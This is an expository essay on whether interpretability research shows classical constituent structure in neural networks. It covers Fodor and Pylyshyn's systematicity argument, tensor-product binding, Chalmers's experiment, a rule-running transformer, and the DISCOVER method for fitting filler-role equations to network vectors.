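# Whether interpretability findings show classical constituent structure in neural networks

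## What is classical constituent structure, and where in a network would one look for it?

A representation has constituent structure when some of its parts are also representations, each with its own meaning, and can recur in other representations. For example, the English sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", which refers to John and also occurs in "Mary loves John" and "John is asleep". Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that human thoughts have this kind of structure, and that thinking consists of operations that depend on it, roughly as the rules of logic depend on the form of a sentence. They call this a classical architecture.

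It is far from obvious that an artificial neural network could have classical constituent structure. A network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up the numbers arriving from other units and passes on a number of its own, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Nobody writes symbols or grammatical rules into the network. Even so, networks now produce fluent English, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which internal parts of a trained network cause its behaviour, have found mechanisms that look much like symbol processing. Millière and Buckner (2026) review some of this work in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. They judge that networks can learn systematic computations over vectors with a hidden compositional structure, and that whether such networks are classical is still debated.

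"Structure" covers several different properties, and an experiment that establishes one may not establish the others. It helps to state the classical requirements precisely enough to test whether a network meets them.

### The two requirements

The requirements for classical constituent structure come mainly from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the then fashionable programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. They wrote that both camps accept that the mind has states that represent the world, and that nobody denies a network could serve as the hardware for a symbol system. The camps disagree about how the representing states are related. In a connectionist model, as Fodor and Pylyshyn saw it, the only basic relation is causal: one node (a unit, or a group of units, to which the modeller has assigned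 a meaning) excites or inhibits another. A classical model also has structural relations, above all the relation of part to whole.

Their illustration is a pair of toy machines that both infer A from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A&B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that exciting the first excites the second. The classical machine has a tape and a rule that writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape. The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains a token of "A", and the rule works by detaching it. The A&B node contains no such token. Its label has parts, but the label is only on the modeller's diagram, and swapping the labels would not change the states the network goes through. Interpretability researchers face a version of this problem whenever they name a pattern of activity "the subject of the sentence", because the name has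 grammatical structure whether or not the pattern does.

Fodor and Pylyshyn define a classical system by two claims:

- Its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some are atomic and some complex, the complex ones have constituents that are themselves atomic or complex, and the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its constituents together with their arrangement.
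- Its operations are structure-sensitive. They apply to representations by their form. The rule that takes P&Q to P works just as well on "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", from which it derives "A or B or C", and it takes no notice of what the letters stand for.

They meant both claims as claims about physical states. A footnote spells out how the correspondence would go. Let F be the mapping from expressions to physical states of the brain or machine. For any expressions P and Q,

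F[P & Q] = B(F[P], F[Q]),

where B is whatever physical relation joins the state for P and the state for Q into the state for P&Q. For the expression "(A&B)&C" the rule applies twice, once to join the state for A&B to the state for C, and once inside, to join A to B. The relation B has to be the same at both levels, or at least do the same work. And the structure has to be a cause. A system could contain beautifully structured expressions and still fail to be classical, if its behaviour did not depend on how they were put together.

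This definition does not require several things that people associate with symbolic computers. A classical system can carry out many operations at once, and it needs neither a central executive nor stored rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that the data structures must be explicit but the whole program can be wired in. Failing to find a written-out rule of grammar among a network's weights is therefore very weak evidence for or against classical structure.

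Their account of what does not count as a constituent is at least as useful. A representation spread over many units has parts, but if those parts don't mean anything, the representation is as atomic as a single node. Features are not enough either. If the concept CUP is a set of features that includes "has a handle", that feature is part of the definition of CUP but not a constituent of it, just as "unmarried" is part of the definition of "bachelor" but not part of the word itself.

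A scheme that gives each filler a separate feature for each role can represent "John loves Mary" as the set {John-as-subject, loves, Mary-as-object}, but it can't always distinguish sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" produce the same set, because nothing in the set ties Mary to the loving. Richer features, such as one for being the agent of a loving of Mary, can fix this, but the number of primitive features then approaches the number of sentences in the language. The scheme also has no single representation of John that moves from role to role, because John-as-subject and John-as-object are separate primitives that share nothing except the spelling of their names.

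### Productivity, systematicity and the dilemma

One long-standing argument that minds are classical is based on productivity, the ability to form indefinitely many representations from a finite stock of parts. People understand sentences they have never encountered, and nothing in their knowledge of English seems to limit how long a sentence can be. A finite system can do this only if it builds complex representations from simpler ones, using rules that can be reapplied to their own output.

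Connectionists denied the premise. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leaders of the movement, pointed out that people do badly on sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which a system with real recursion should handle without difficulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that some recursive sentences are easy, such as those in the nursery rhyme about Jack's house ("the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat"), and that limits of memory explain the hard ones. But the original argument depends on an idealisation, since nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts, so they set it aside in favour of one with a weaker premise.

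That premise is systematicity, the fact that anyone who can think or say one thing can also think or say its rearrangements. English speakers who can say that John loves Mary can also say that Mary loves John. (The 1988 text uses "the girl" in place of Mary.) Someone who had learned the language by memorising a phrase book could easily know one sentence and not the other, because each entry is a separate item. Constituent structure explains why real speakers are different. If "John" and "Mary" are both noun phrases, "loves" is a transitive verb, and any sequence of noun phrase, transitive verb and noun phrase is a sentence, then anyone who knows the grammar and the words can form all four combinations, including "John loves John".

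The same goes for thought. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and the simplest explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the pattern probably extends to animals. It would be strange to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. They found the pattern in inference too. Real minds do not seem to be able to infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". A network can model a mind with that gap, because it can have a node for "P and Q and R" that leads to P without a corresponding link from "P and Q".

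A connectionist could build a network that has a node for "Mary loves John" wherever it has one for "John loves Mary". The 1988 paper replies that this stipulates systematicity without explaining it. It argues that something must ensure that nature produces only systematic minds, and that the only mechanism then known was classical architecture.

This leaves the connectionist with a dilemma. If the network has no structured representations, it cannot explain systematicity, so it is a poor theory of the mind. If it does have them, along with operations that respond to their structure, it merely implements a classical system. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to networks as implementations. They compared them to the VAX, a computer of the period, which can be correctly described as a network of elements that pass excitation along and switch at thresholds. At the level where it processes representations,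 the VAX is still an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine.

"Implements" has a technical meaning here. According to *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996), a lower-level account implements a higher-level one if and only if the higher-level account gives a complete, precise, algorithmic description of how the system evolves. Machine language implements Pascal in this sense, since a Pascal program fully describes what the computer will do at that level. By this standard, if a symbolic description fits a network only roughly, the network does not implement that symbol system.

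### The tokening condition

It is easy to see whether a complex representation contains its parts when it is written on paper, but not when it is in a network. In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin gave a criterion in a reply to Paul Smolensky, who had proposed encoding sentence structure in vectors, or lists of numbers. They stipulated that one expression type is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Murat Aydede, *Language of Thought*, 1997).

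To token a representation is to have it physically present on a given occasion. Writing "John loves Mary", for example, requires writing "John", "loves" and "Mary". Likewise, if a system uses classical constituents to represent that John loves Mary, it must at that moment contain a state that represents John. Being able to produce such a state when needed is not enough. As Aydede reconstructs the reasoning, this requirement was imposed because absent constituents cannot cause anything, so no operation could be sensitive to them. Aydede himself thinks the requirement concerns implementation and is not part of what makes something a language of thought. Whether a vector can meet it is disputed.

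The condition is stated with "only if", so occurring together is necessary for classical constituency but not sufficient. In the earlier toy network, the A&B node excites the A node. Once the network has settled, A is active whenever A&B is, but the A node is still not part of the A&B node.

### Five conditions

With the tokening condition added, the classical position separates into five conditions that one can check one at a time.

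1. Constituents are tokened. Whenever the system represents that John loves Mary, states that represent John, loving and Mary are present in it as parts of that representation.
2. The same constituent recurs in every role. The state that stands for John when he does the loving also stands for him when Mary loves him.
3. Operations apply by form, whatever the fillers. A process that finds the object of a sentence works for "Mary", for "the girl", and for a name the system has never met in that position.
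4. Structures nest. A complex representation can itself be a constituent of a larger one, as "John loves Mary" is in "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", and the same way of joining parts serves at each level.
5. Systematicity follows from the architecture and is no accident of training. A system of this kind that can represent that John loves Mary could not fail to be able to represent that Mary loves John.

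A system can meet some of these conditions and not others. The scheme with separate features for John-as-subject and John-as-object has something that stands for John in every sentence about him, but it fails condition 2. A system that used the same representation of John everywhere but relied on a separately learned association for each verb would satisfy condition 2 but violate condition 3. Another system might handle simple sentences correctly but have no way to put one sentence inside another.

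It is hard to say how strictly to read "the same" in condition 2. Smolensky had suggested that a symbol's meanings in different contexts share only a family resemblance. For example, comparing a can with coffee to a can without it yields a different representation of coffee than comparing a man with coffee to a man without it. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This is valid because "slower than" picks out one relation throughout. If it picked out two merely similar relations, we would need an account of similarity that still guarantees the conclusion, and they knew of none. But they also allowed that a word need make only approximately the same contribution to each sentence, and that the physical relation between parts may be functionally equivalent from case to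 case instead of identical. So it seems fair to let a network's representation of John vary somewhat with context, provided that the operations that use it treat the variants alike.

Condition 5 concerns what a kind of system must be like, while the others concern what a given system is like. Even classical systems may have trouble meeting it. In the lecture slides *Fodor & Pylyshyn 1998 Lake & Baroni 2018*, Jacob Andreas (2020) writes down an ordinary symbolic grammar in which subjects come from one class of noun phrases and objects from another. That grammar can generate "the cat sat on the mat" but not "the mat sat on the cat". English has a use for such a distinction, because "the cat sat on itself" is a sentence and "itself sat on the cat" is not. Andreas concludes that systematicity depends on how one sets a model up and not just on which class of model it belongs to. If so, classical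 architecture does not by itself guarantee systematicity, and whether networks must guarantee it is open to argument.

Recent defenders of the language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking takes place in a sentence-like inner code, use a looser test. In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum listed six properties for recognising such a code, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains. Three of the properties match conditions listed above fairly well.

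| Property | What it amounts to | Nearest condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrete constituents | One can take "red" out of the phrase "a red dog"; one cannot take the red out of a picture of a red dog and leave the dog shape behind | 1 |
| Role-filler independence | Abdel remains the same element whether he drives Louise or she drives him | 2 |
| Predicate-argument structure | Applying "fly" to "pigs" gives something true or false | none |
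| Logical operators | The code has elements such as "not" and "if… then" | 4, in part |
| Inferential promiscuity | Thoughts lead automatically to other thoughts in virtue of their form | 3 |
| Abstract content | The code can represent things like justice, which have no characteristic look or sound | none |

The match for logical operators is partial. "Not" takes a whole sentence and yields a new one, which is a case of nesting, but a system could nest its structures without having negation. Nothing in the table corresponds to condition 5. Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors treat the six as a cluster, in which the presence of one makes the others more likely, but a language of thought may lack one or more. On that approach a network could be more or less language-like, whereas it either meets the 1988 definition or doesn't.

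### Where to look in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that Millière and Buckner describe in outline. A language model learns to predict text. Given a sequence, it assigns a probability to every possible next item, and to write, it picks a likely item, adds it to the sequence and starts again. The items are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. ("Token" in this sense has nothing to do with tokening a representation; the overlap is unfortunate.)

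The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that can be thought of as a position in a space with that many dimensions. The vector for "John" is generic at first. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts it based on the surrounding text.

Attention heads do much of the adjusting. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens available at that position (in a model that generates text, that token and the ones before it) and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", a head might bring information about "class" to the position of "it". Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and different heads can specialise in different relations, such as the one between a verb and its subject. Layers usually also contain a second kind of component, which processes the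 vector at each position separately.

Both kinds of component add their output to the vector they work on rather than replacing it. The vector at each position therefore starts as the generic token vector and accumulates contributions through the layers. This running total is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, which makes it the main channel by which one part of the network affects another.

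Constituents would have to be in the network's activations, above all in the vectors in the residual stream. The tokening condition concerns what is present on a given occasion, and the activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Conditions 1, 2 and 4 are mostly about the residual stream vectors, and condition 3 is about what the heads and other components do to them.

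The states worth examining are further up in the network, after the heads have mixed information from different positions. A transformer reading "John loves Mary" has a vector at each word's position, so in one sense the parts are lined up side by side, as they are on the classical machine's tape. The generic vector for "John" is also the same wherever the word appears, so condition 2 holds at the bottom of the network almost by construction. But both facts only reflect the input. A model that has understood the sentence must somewhere represent that John does the loving and Mary is loved, and the generic vectors don't represent this, since they are the same in "Mary loves John".

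### Probing, patching and ablation

Researchers examine those states with three basic methods. One is the probe, a small classifier, separate from the model, that is trained to extract some piece of information from the model's internal vectors. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. Researchers collect many sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural, record the model's vectors at a certain layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe then does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the vectors carry information about number.

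That does not show that the model uses the information. A probe establishes a correlation between a vector and a property of the sentence, but vectors in the residual stream carry a lot of information, some of it a by-product of other computations. A powerful probe can also compute the answer from raw material in the vector, so that the grammatical analysis takes place in the probe and not in the model. This matters for constituency because the second classical requirement is that structure should cause behaviour, and a successful probe might only supply an accurate label, like those in the toy network.

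To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, one has to intervene on the network. Ablation removes either a whole component, by setting its output to zero or to an average value, or one kind of information within a vector. The standard test sentence for number begins "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb has to agree with "keys" but the nearer noun, "cabinet", could lead the model to choose a singular verb. In 2022 Lasri and colleagues erased information about number from a model's internal states, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner take this as strong evidence that the model had been relying on that information. Removing a whole component is a less specific test. A loss of performance shows that the component mattered but not what it contributed, and the absence of a loss may only mean that another component compensated.

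Patching replaces a state in one run with the corresponding state from another. Suppose a model reads "John loves Mary" and must then complete "The person John loves is". In a second run, the first sentence is "John loves Susan" and the rest is the same. The researcher copies the vector at one position and layer from the Susan run, writes it into the same place in the Mary run, and runs the remaining layers. If the model now answers "Susan", the copied vector carried the identity of the person loved, and the later layers used it from there. If the answer stays "Mary", either the information was elsewhere or the later layers weren't using it from there. Patching is more informative than ablation because the researcher can predict a specific new answer, not just a worse one.

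Probes and interventions are most convincing together, and a model's errors are a good place to combine them. Millière and Buckner suggest using a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly produces a plural verb. If a probe classifies the internal state as plural, and shifting only that state towards singular corrects the verb, this is good, though not conclusive, evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject's number and that this caused the error.

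The methods suit some of the five conditions better than others. For condition 2, one can train a probe on John as subject and test it on John as object, then patch the vector from one role into the other. For condition 3, one can change the fillers and see whether the same heads still perform the same function. Condition 5 is harder to test because all three methods examine a single trained network. Even if they showed that a model handles "Mary loves John" with exactly the mechanism it uses for "John loves Mary", a second network of the same design, trained on other text, might not do so. Testing condition 5 requires comparing many networks with different training data and designs.

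## Can a single vector contain constituents?

A classical machine can write "John", "loves" and "Mary" side by side on its tape, but a neural network often has to represent a whole clause in one vector. Whether that vector can contain constituents depends on how the network combines the vectors for the parts.

Adding concept vectors together is not enough to represent constituents. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that much interpretability research treats a network's vector as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. If the vector for cats is (1, 0) and the vector for dogs is (1, 1), and we leave out the verb for simplicity, then "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 1). The sum records which animals are involved but not which one does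 the chasing. To distinguish the two sentences, a network needs some way of binding each animal to its position.

### Tensor products

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky treated a structure as a set of fillers (its elements), each paired with a role (the position it occupies). Fillers and roles both have vectors. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the products in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. This multiplication is the tensor product, written ⊗. The grids for all the pairs, added together, represent the whole structure:

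T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). The two sentences then work out as follows.

| Step | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject pair | rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Object pair | rows (1, −1) and (1, −1) | rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) |
| Sum | rows (2, 0) and (1, −1) | rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Sum multiplied by (½, ½) | (1, 0), cats | (1, 1), dogs |
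| Sum multiplied by (½, −½) | (1, 1), dogs | (1, 0), cats |

The sums differ, so the representation keeps the order. The grid for "cats chase dogs" can also be written in a line, as the single vector (2, 0, 1, −1).

The last two rows of the table show unbinding, which recovers a filler from the whole. Multiplying the vector (½, ½) by the subject role gives ½ + ½ = 1, and multiplying it by the object role gives ½ − ½ = 0, so it recovers whatever fills the subject role and cancels the rest. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Without independence, recovery is not exact, though McCoy and colleagues note that it can still be highly accurate.

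This scheme avoids a weakness of the one with separate features for John-as-subject and John-as-object, which share only a name. Cats-as-subject and cats-as-object are still different grids, but both are products of the same filler vector, and unbinding either one returns (1, 0). Structures can also nest, because a complete representation can serve as a filler. Aydede gives the example of binding the vector for "John loves Mary" to the role of left-hand conjunct to build "John loves Mary and Mike hates John". Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the representation. For example, binding a filler of four numbers to a role of two numbers gives eight.

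In one special case, the parts occupy separate positions. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), "cats chase dogs" becomes a grid whose first column is (1, 0) for cats and whose second column is (1, 1) for dogs. Each role has its own register, a block of units reserved for its filler. The roles in the table have no registers, so cats and dogs both contribute to the same numbers. The 2 in the top row is a 1 from cats plus a 1 from dogs, and the 0 next to it is a 1 and a −1 that cancel. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, call such a representation fully distributed, meaning that in the general case every number helps to encode the filler of every role.

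### Fodor and McLaughlin's objection

Fodor and McLaughlin objected in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991) that a tensor product can represent a sentence's structure without having that structure itself. When a network represents "cats chase dogs", four units have the activities 2, 0, 1 and −1. No group of units has the pattern for cats or the grid for cats-as-subject. A mathematician can write the vector as a sum of two grids, but the network contains only the total. By their tokening condition, the constituents are therefore absent and can't cause anything the network does. In a passage that Aydede quotes, they wrote that it would be "a miracle" if the effects of a complex vector were nevertheless sensitive to its constituent structure.

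The objection is stronger than it may look, because the same four numbers can be decomposed in other ways. With the register roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid for "cats chase dogs" has (2, 1) as its subject and (0, −1) as its object, and neither is the vector for cats or dogs. Both decompositions are arithmetically valid. The sum over fillers and roles could be like the label "A&B" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network, a description that has parts although the thing it describes has none.

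One answer is that the way the rest of the network uses the vector supports one decomposition over others. Suppose the connections to the next layer multiply the vector by (½, ½). That layer then receives (1, 0) if cats are the subject and (1, 1) if dogs are, and later processing depends on which it receives. The register reading would not predict this. But a classicist can readily accept this answer. The constituent is now present in the next layer, and if every operation has to begin by extracting constituents, the network is processing symbols classically and using vectors to store them.

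A better answer is that a network can operate on the whole vector without extracting anything. Smolensky and colleagues explain that tensor products allow this by design, since a linear transformation, implemented as one set of fixed connections, can act on all the parts of a structure in parallel. This works because multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each of its terms and adding the results. For example, with the roles in the table, a network can exchange subject and object by reversing the sign of the second column. Rows (2, 0) and (1, −1) become rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), which is "dogs chase cats". The reversal turns the subject role (1, 1) into the object role (1, −1) and vice versa, but doesn't change the fillers. The same connections therefore work for any two fillers, including ones the network has never processed. The operation is structure-sensitive, even though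 no unit or group of units holds cats or dogs at any point.

A classicist may still ask what caused the result, and the answer seems to be four activities and some connection weights. Smolensky conceded something like this. Millière (2022), in *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency*, quotes Smolensky's 1995 statement that no complete and precise account of mental processes can be given solely in terms of constituents whose meaning is independent of context. On this view, the vectors cause the behavior, and the symbol structures they encode explain why it is systematic. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work*, described the position as one on which vectors encode classical trees, and he rejected it. Fodor and Smolensky disagree about whether constituents can explain what a system does if they are not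 separate causes within it.

### Two kinds of compositionality

The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought the argument conflated two ways of building complex representations. In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (1989), he calls a scheme concatenative if each complex expression literally contains a token of every constituent, as in written English and logical notation. Some part or feature of the expression must meet the criteria for being that constituent. A functionally compositional scheme needs only general and reliable procedures for building expressions from their constituents and recovering those constituents, whether or not the expressions contain them.

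Van Gelder's example is Gödel numbering, a technique from logic that turns formulas into numbers. If the negation sign is 3 and the sentence letter P is 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Factorising 1944 recovers the exponents 3 and 5, and hence the formula, but the written numeral contains neither a 3 nor a 5. Van Gelder observes that no part of 1944 has the flat top that every 5 has.

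According to van Gelder, classical theories require concatenation, while tensor products and similar schemes are only functionally compositional. He didn't infer that these schemes lack structure, because expressions built in similar ways tend to get similar vectors, and a process could respond to that similarity. He thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had left out distributed representations that are not atomic. He admitted that connectionists had "scarcely begun" to devise processes that use such structure. In his view, the best argument for the classical approach was that these processes might prove infeasible for anything as complex as human thought.

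Aydede accepts most of this but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that propositional logic can be specified without choosing any notation. Different constituents, or different ways of joining them, must always yield different expressions, and some effective procedure must recover the constituents. Gödel numerals meet these conditions as well as written formulas do. In his view, if vectors also meet them, they have syntax in the full sense, and a network that processes them according to that syntax has a language of thought, though of a new and interesting kind. He is less sure that actual networks could keep arbitrarily long expressions distinct, as propositional logic requires. Van Gelder and Aydede could agree about everything a particular network does and still disagree about whether it is classical.

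### Chalmers's experiment

In 1990 David Chalmers tested whether networks could work on a compressed vector directly, without unpacking it first. Nobody doubted that they could unpack it and then work on the pieces. *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993) describes the design, in which every sentence had the form "John loves Michael" or "Michael is loved by John". With five fillers for each of the subject, verb and object slots, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

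One network, a recursive auto-associative memory of the kind Jordan Pollack designed, learned to compress the sentences. It received three words, each a pattern over 13 units, passed these 39 numbers through a middle layer of 13 units, and learned to reproduce all 39 as output. After training, the 13 activities in the middle layer served as a compressed representation of the three words, and the second half of the network served as a decoder. A compressed phrase is the same size as a word, so it can be fed back in as part of a larger phrase. The passive sentences required this because "is loved" and "by John" are themselves phrases.

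Chalmers trained a second, smaller network to turn the compressed vector for an active sentence into the compressed vector for its passive. He trained it on 75 pairs, then tested it on the 50 active sentences that were not in the training set. He used the decoder only afterwards, to check the outputs, and all 50 were right. The transformation from passive to active also worked perfectly. A network that had only memorised the 75 pairs would have done no better than chance on the new sentences.

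This is good evidence against the claim that structure-sensitive processing needs explicit tokens of the constituents, but its scope is narrow. The compression network had trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the transformation network. A later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, reports that the compression network generalised poorly when Chalmers trained it on a sample of the sentences, but that a different coding of the words gave 100% generalisation. The transformation network trained on 75 sentences chosen at random from 125, so every name had almost certainly appeared as both subject and object, and the experiment didn't test a familiar name in an unfamiliar role. No sentence contained another sentence. The transformation network's middle layer may also have separated the words, even though no decoder ran between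 input and output. Chalmers did not offer the experiment as a model of learning, since people can form a passive without first seeing more than half of all possible sentences.

Fodor and McLaughlin had already addressed results of this kind when a reviewer asked whether a network might respond to constituents without making them explicit. In the reply that Chalmers quotes, they said this missed the point, because connectionists had to explain how systematicity could be a law, not just show that a systematic network is possible. One can wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but one can just as well wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents some unrelated zSq.

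Chalmers replied that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either, yet nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. He argued that the question is whether a system would still become systematic if it developed in different circumstances. To answer it, connectionists need to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces that property. He thought they had done only the first. His experiment therefore bears on whether constituents must be tokened and whether operations can apply by form, but it leaves open whether systematicity follows from the architecture. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Lars Niklasson and van Gelder wrote that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that any such model explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

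### A transformer built to run rules

Chalmers's networks handled one transformation of very short sentences. Three decades later, in their *Mechanisms* paper (first released in 2024), Smolensky and colleagues built a transformer to find out what one could do in principle. It had to infer a template from one example and apply it to new material. A prompt might pair "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then supply "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The right continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Other prompts consist entirely of random symbols, so that knowledge of English can't help.

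The network runs a production system, a list of rules that each perform an action when a condition is met. A condition can only test whether variables have particular values, and an action can only write values into variables. For example, if the previous symbol belongs to a region labelled XQ and the current symbol has no region yet, one rule puts the current symbol in XQ too. The rule repeats until nothing changes, which spreads the label rightwards along a phrase.

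Attention can carry out such rules naturally. A head compares a vector at the current position, called the query, with a vector at each available position, called the key. Where they match, it copies a third vector, the value, to the current position. In the constructed network, the residual stream at each position stores the variables for one symbol, and each layer carries out a rule. Matching a query to a key tests the rule's condition, and the value vector performs its action. Symbols belong to the same phrase when they have the same value for a certain variable, and a nested set of such variables represents phrases within phrases.

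A compiler translates programs in this rule language into connection weights. Smolensky and colleagues prove that the language is Turing universal, so it can express any computation. The program describes exactly what the resulting network does, which makes the network an implementation in the strict sense, of the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed. The close correspondence between the rules and the working parts of a transformer is new. It isn't perfect, because this version is built only from all-or-nothing attention and, unlike standard transformers, can repeat layers.

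The main version stores each variable in its own register, but in an appendix Smolensky and colleagues show that the program would run just as well on fully distributed tensor products, as long as the role vectors are perpendicular and all role and filler vectors have length 1. The network can then check a whole structure without unpacking it. To test a condition, it takes the dot product of the query and the key and divides by the number of variables in the condition. Each matching variable adds 1 to the dot product and each mismatch adds less, so the result is 1 only if every variable matches.

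None of this shows what happens in training. The researchers chose this network's weights, whereas a language model's weights come from gradual adjustments that improve its predictions. Many different settings of the weights could predict the training text well, and some might amount to a patchwork of special cases rather than general rules. Smolensky and colleagues state that their work is about computability, not learnability. They also summarise a 2023 study in which Friedman and colleagues trained transformers restricted so that their weights would translate into readable programs. These transformers learned simpler tasks but struggled to handle long inputs and to find compact programs.

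Universality slightly supports Fodor and McLaughlin's argument. An architecture that can run any program can run one that handles "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". So if trained transformers turn out to be systematic, part of the explanation must lie in the data or the training. Smolensky and colleagues think it entirely possible that a trained transformer computes in much the same way as their own transformer, with distributed vectors in place of registers, but they leave this as a hypothesis to test.

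### What "tokened" should mean

Even if a trained network did compute this way, it would still be unclear whether its constituents were tokened. Smolensky and colleagues carry out the actions of their rules with edits like the following one. Suppose the vector for birds is (0, 1), and we want to change "cats chase dogs" into "birds chase dogs". We subtract the old subject from the new one, (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), bind the difference to the subject role, and add the result to the grid. The new grid has rows (1, −1) and (2, 0). Unbinding it gives birds as the subject and still gives dogs as the object. The edit has changed all four numbers in the grid, even though it replaced only one constituent and left the other alone.

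On a strict reading, a constituent is tokened only if some separable part of the system's physical state is that constituent. The version with registers meets this condition, but the distributed vector doesn't, because no unit or group of units in it is the subject. This reading keeps the plain sense in which "A" is part of "A&B" on a tape. The parts needn't be spatial. In *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, Eric Lormand notes that the parts of a spoken sentence are parts in time. The drawback is that two networks could run the same program, give the same answers and respond in the same way to the same edits, yet only one of them would be classical. That is awkward if we care about constituents because they explain behaviour.

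The alternative is to count a constituent as tokened if it is a component of the state that can be changed independently and has its own effect on what the system does next. An aircraft has only one velocity, but the northward component of that velocity determines when the aircraft crosses a given latitude. The distributed vector can meet this criterion. The A&B node in Fodor and Pylyshyn's network still fails, because nothing in it can be changed for A alone. It is not enough for an observer to be able to work out the parts. The factors of 1944 are constituents of the numeral in a machine that uses them, but not in one that merely copies the numeral. By this criterion, constituents are no longer parts in the ordinary sense, and Fodor and McLaughlin would say that this abandons the classical idea.

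The strict reading rules out fully distributed vectors without any experiment. The looser reading requires finding out whether a particular trained network has such components and whether its later layers use them.

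## Do the representations of trained networks break down into fillers and roles?

McCoy and colleagues looked for fillers and roles in networks that nobody had designed to contain them. Their method, DISCOVER, fits a tensor product equation to the vectors that a trained network produces, then replaces those vectors with the equation's. If the network still gives the right answers, the equation has captured the information that the network's later layers need. They tried this on small networks that rearrange lists of letters and on seven large language models, and they used the fitted equations to edit sentences and programs inside one of those language models.

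### Fitting an equation to a network

McCoy and colleagues' running example is a network that reverses lists, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder reads the letters and produces a single vector of 64 numbers. Its decoder receives only this vector and writes out the reversed list. They trained ten copies of the network, and all ten correctly reversed every list in a test set of lists not used in training. The 64 numbers must therefore record which letters the list contained and in what order.

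The first step in DISCOVER is to choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the positions that the network distinguishes. The fillers are the letters. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-to-right | second | 6 |
| Right-to-left | third from last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second from the left and third from the right | 21 |
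| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present (the same for every letter) | 1 |

The second step is to fit the equation. It is the usual sum of filler-role products, followed by a linear transformation:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until E is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for the same list. W is included because a network could use tensor products in a stretched or rotated coordinate system, in which case a direct comparison would not reveal the structure. The fillers and roles have 20 numbers each, so their products have 400, which W also reduces to 64.

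In the third step, substitution, the decoder receives the equation's vector instead of the encoder's, with the decoder's weights unchanged. The score is the percentage of test lists for which the decoder still outputs the whole answer correctly.

Every role scheme could score badly, because an equation of this form puts strict constraints on the vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. A network can compute almost any function of its input, so its vectors need not meet these constraints. In the reversing network, left-to-right roles did badly and right-to-left roles did well, which makes sense because the network has to output the last letter first. Bidirectional roles scored at least 99.98% in all ten copies.

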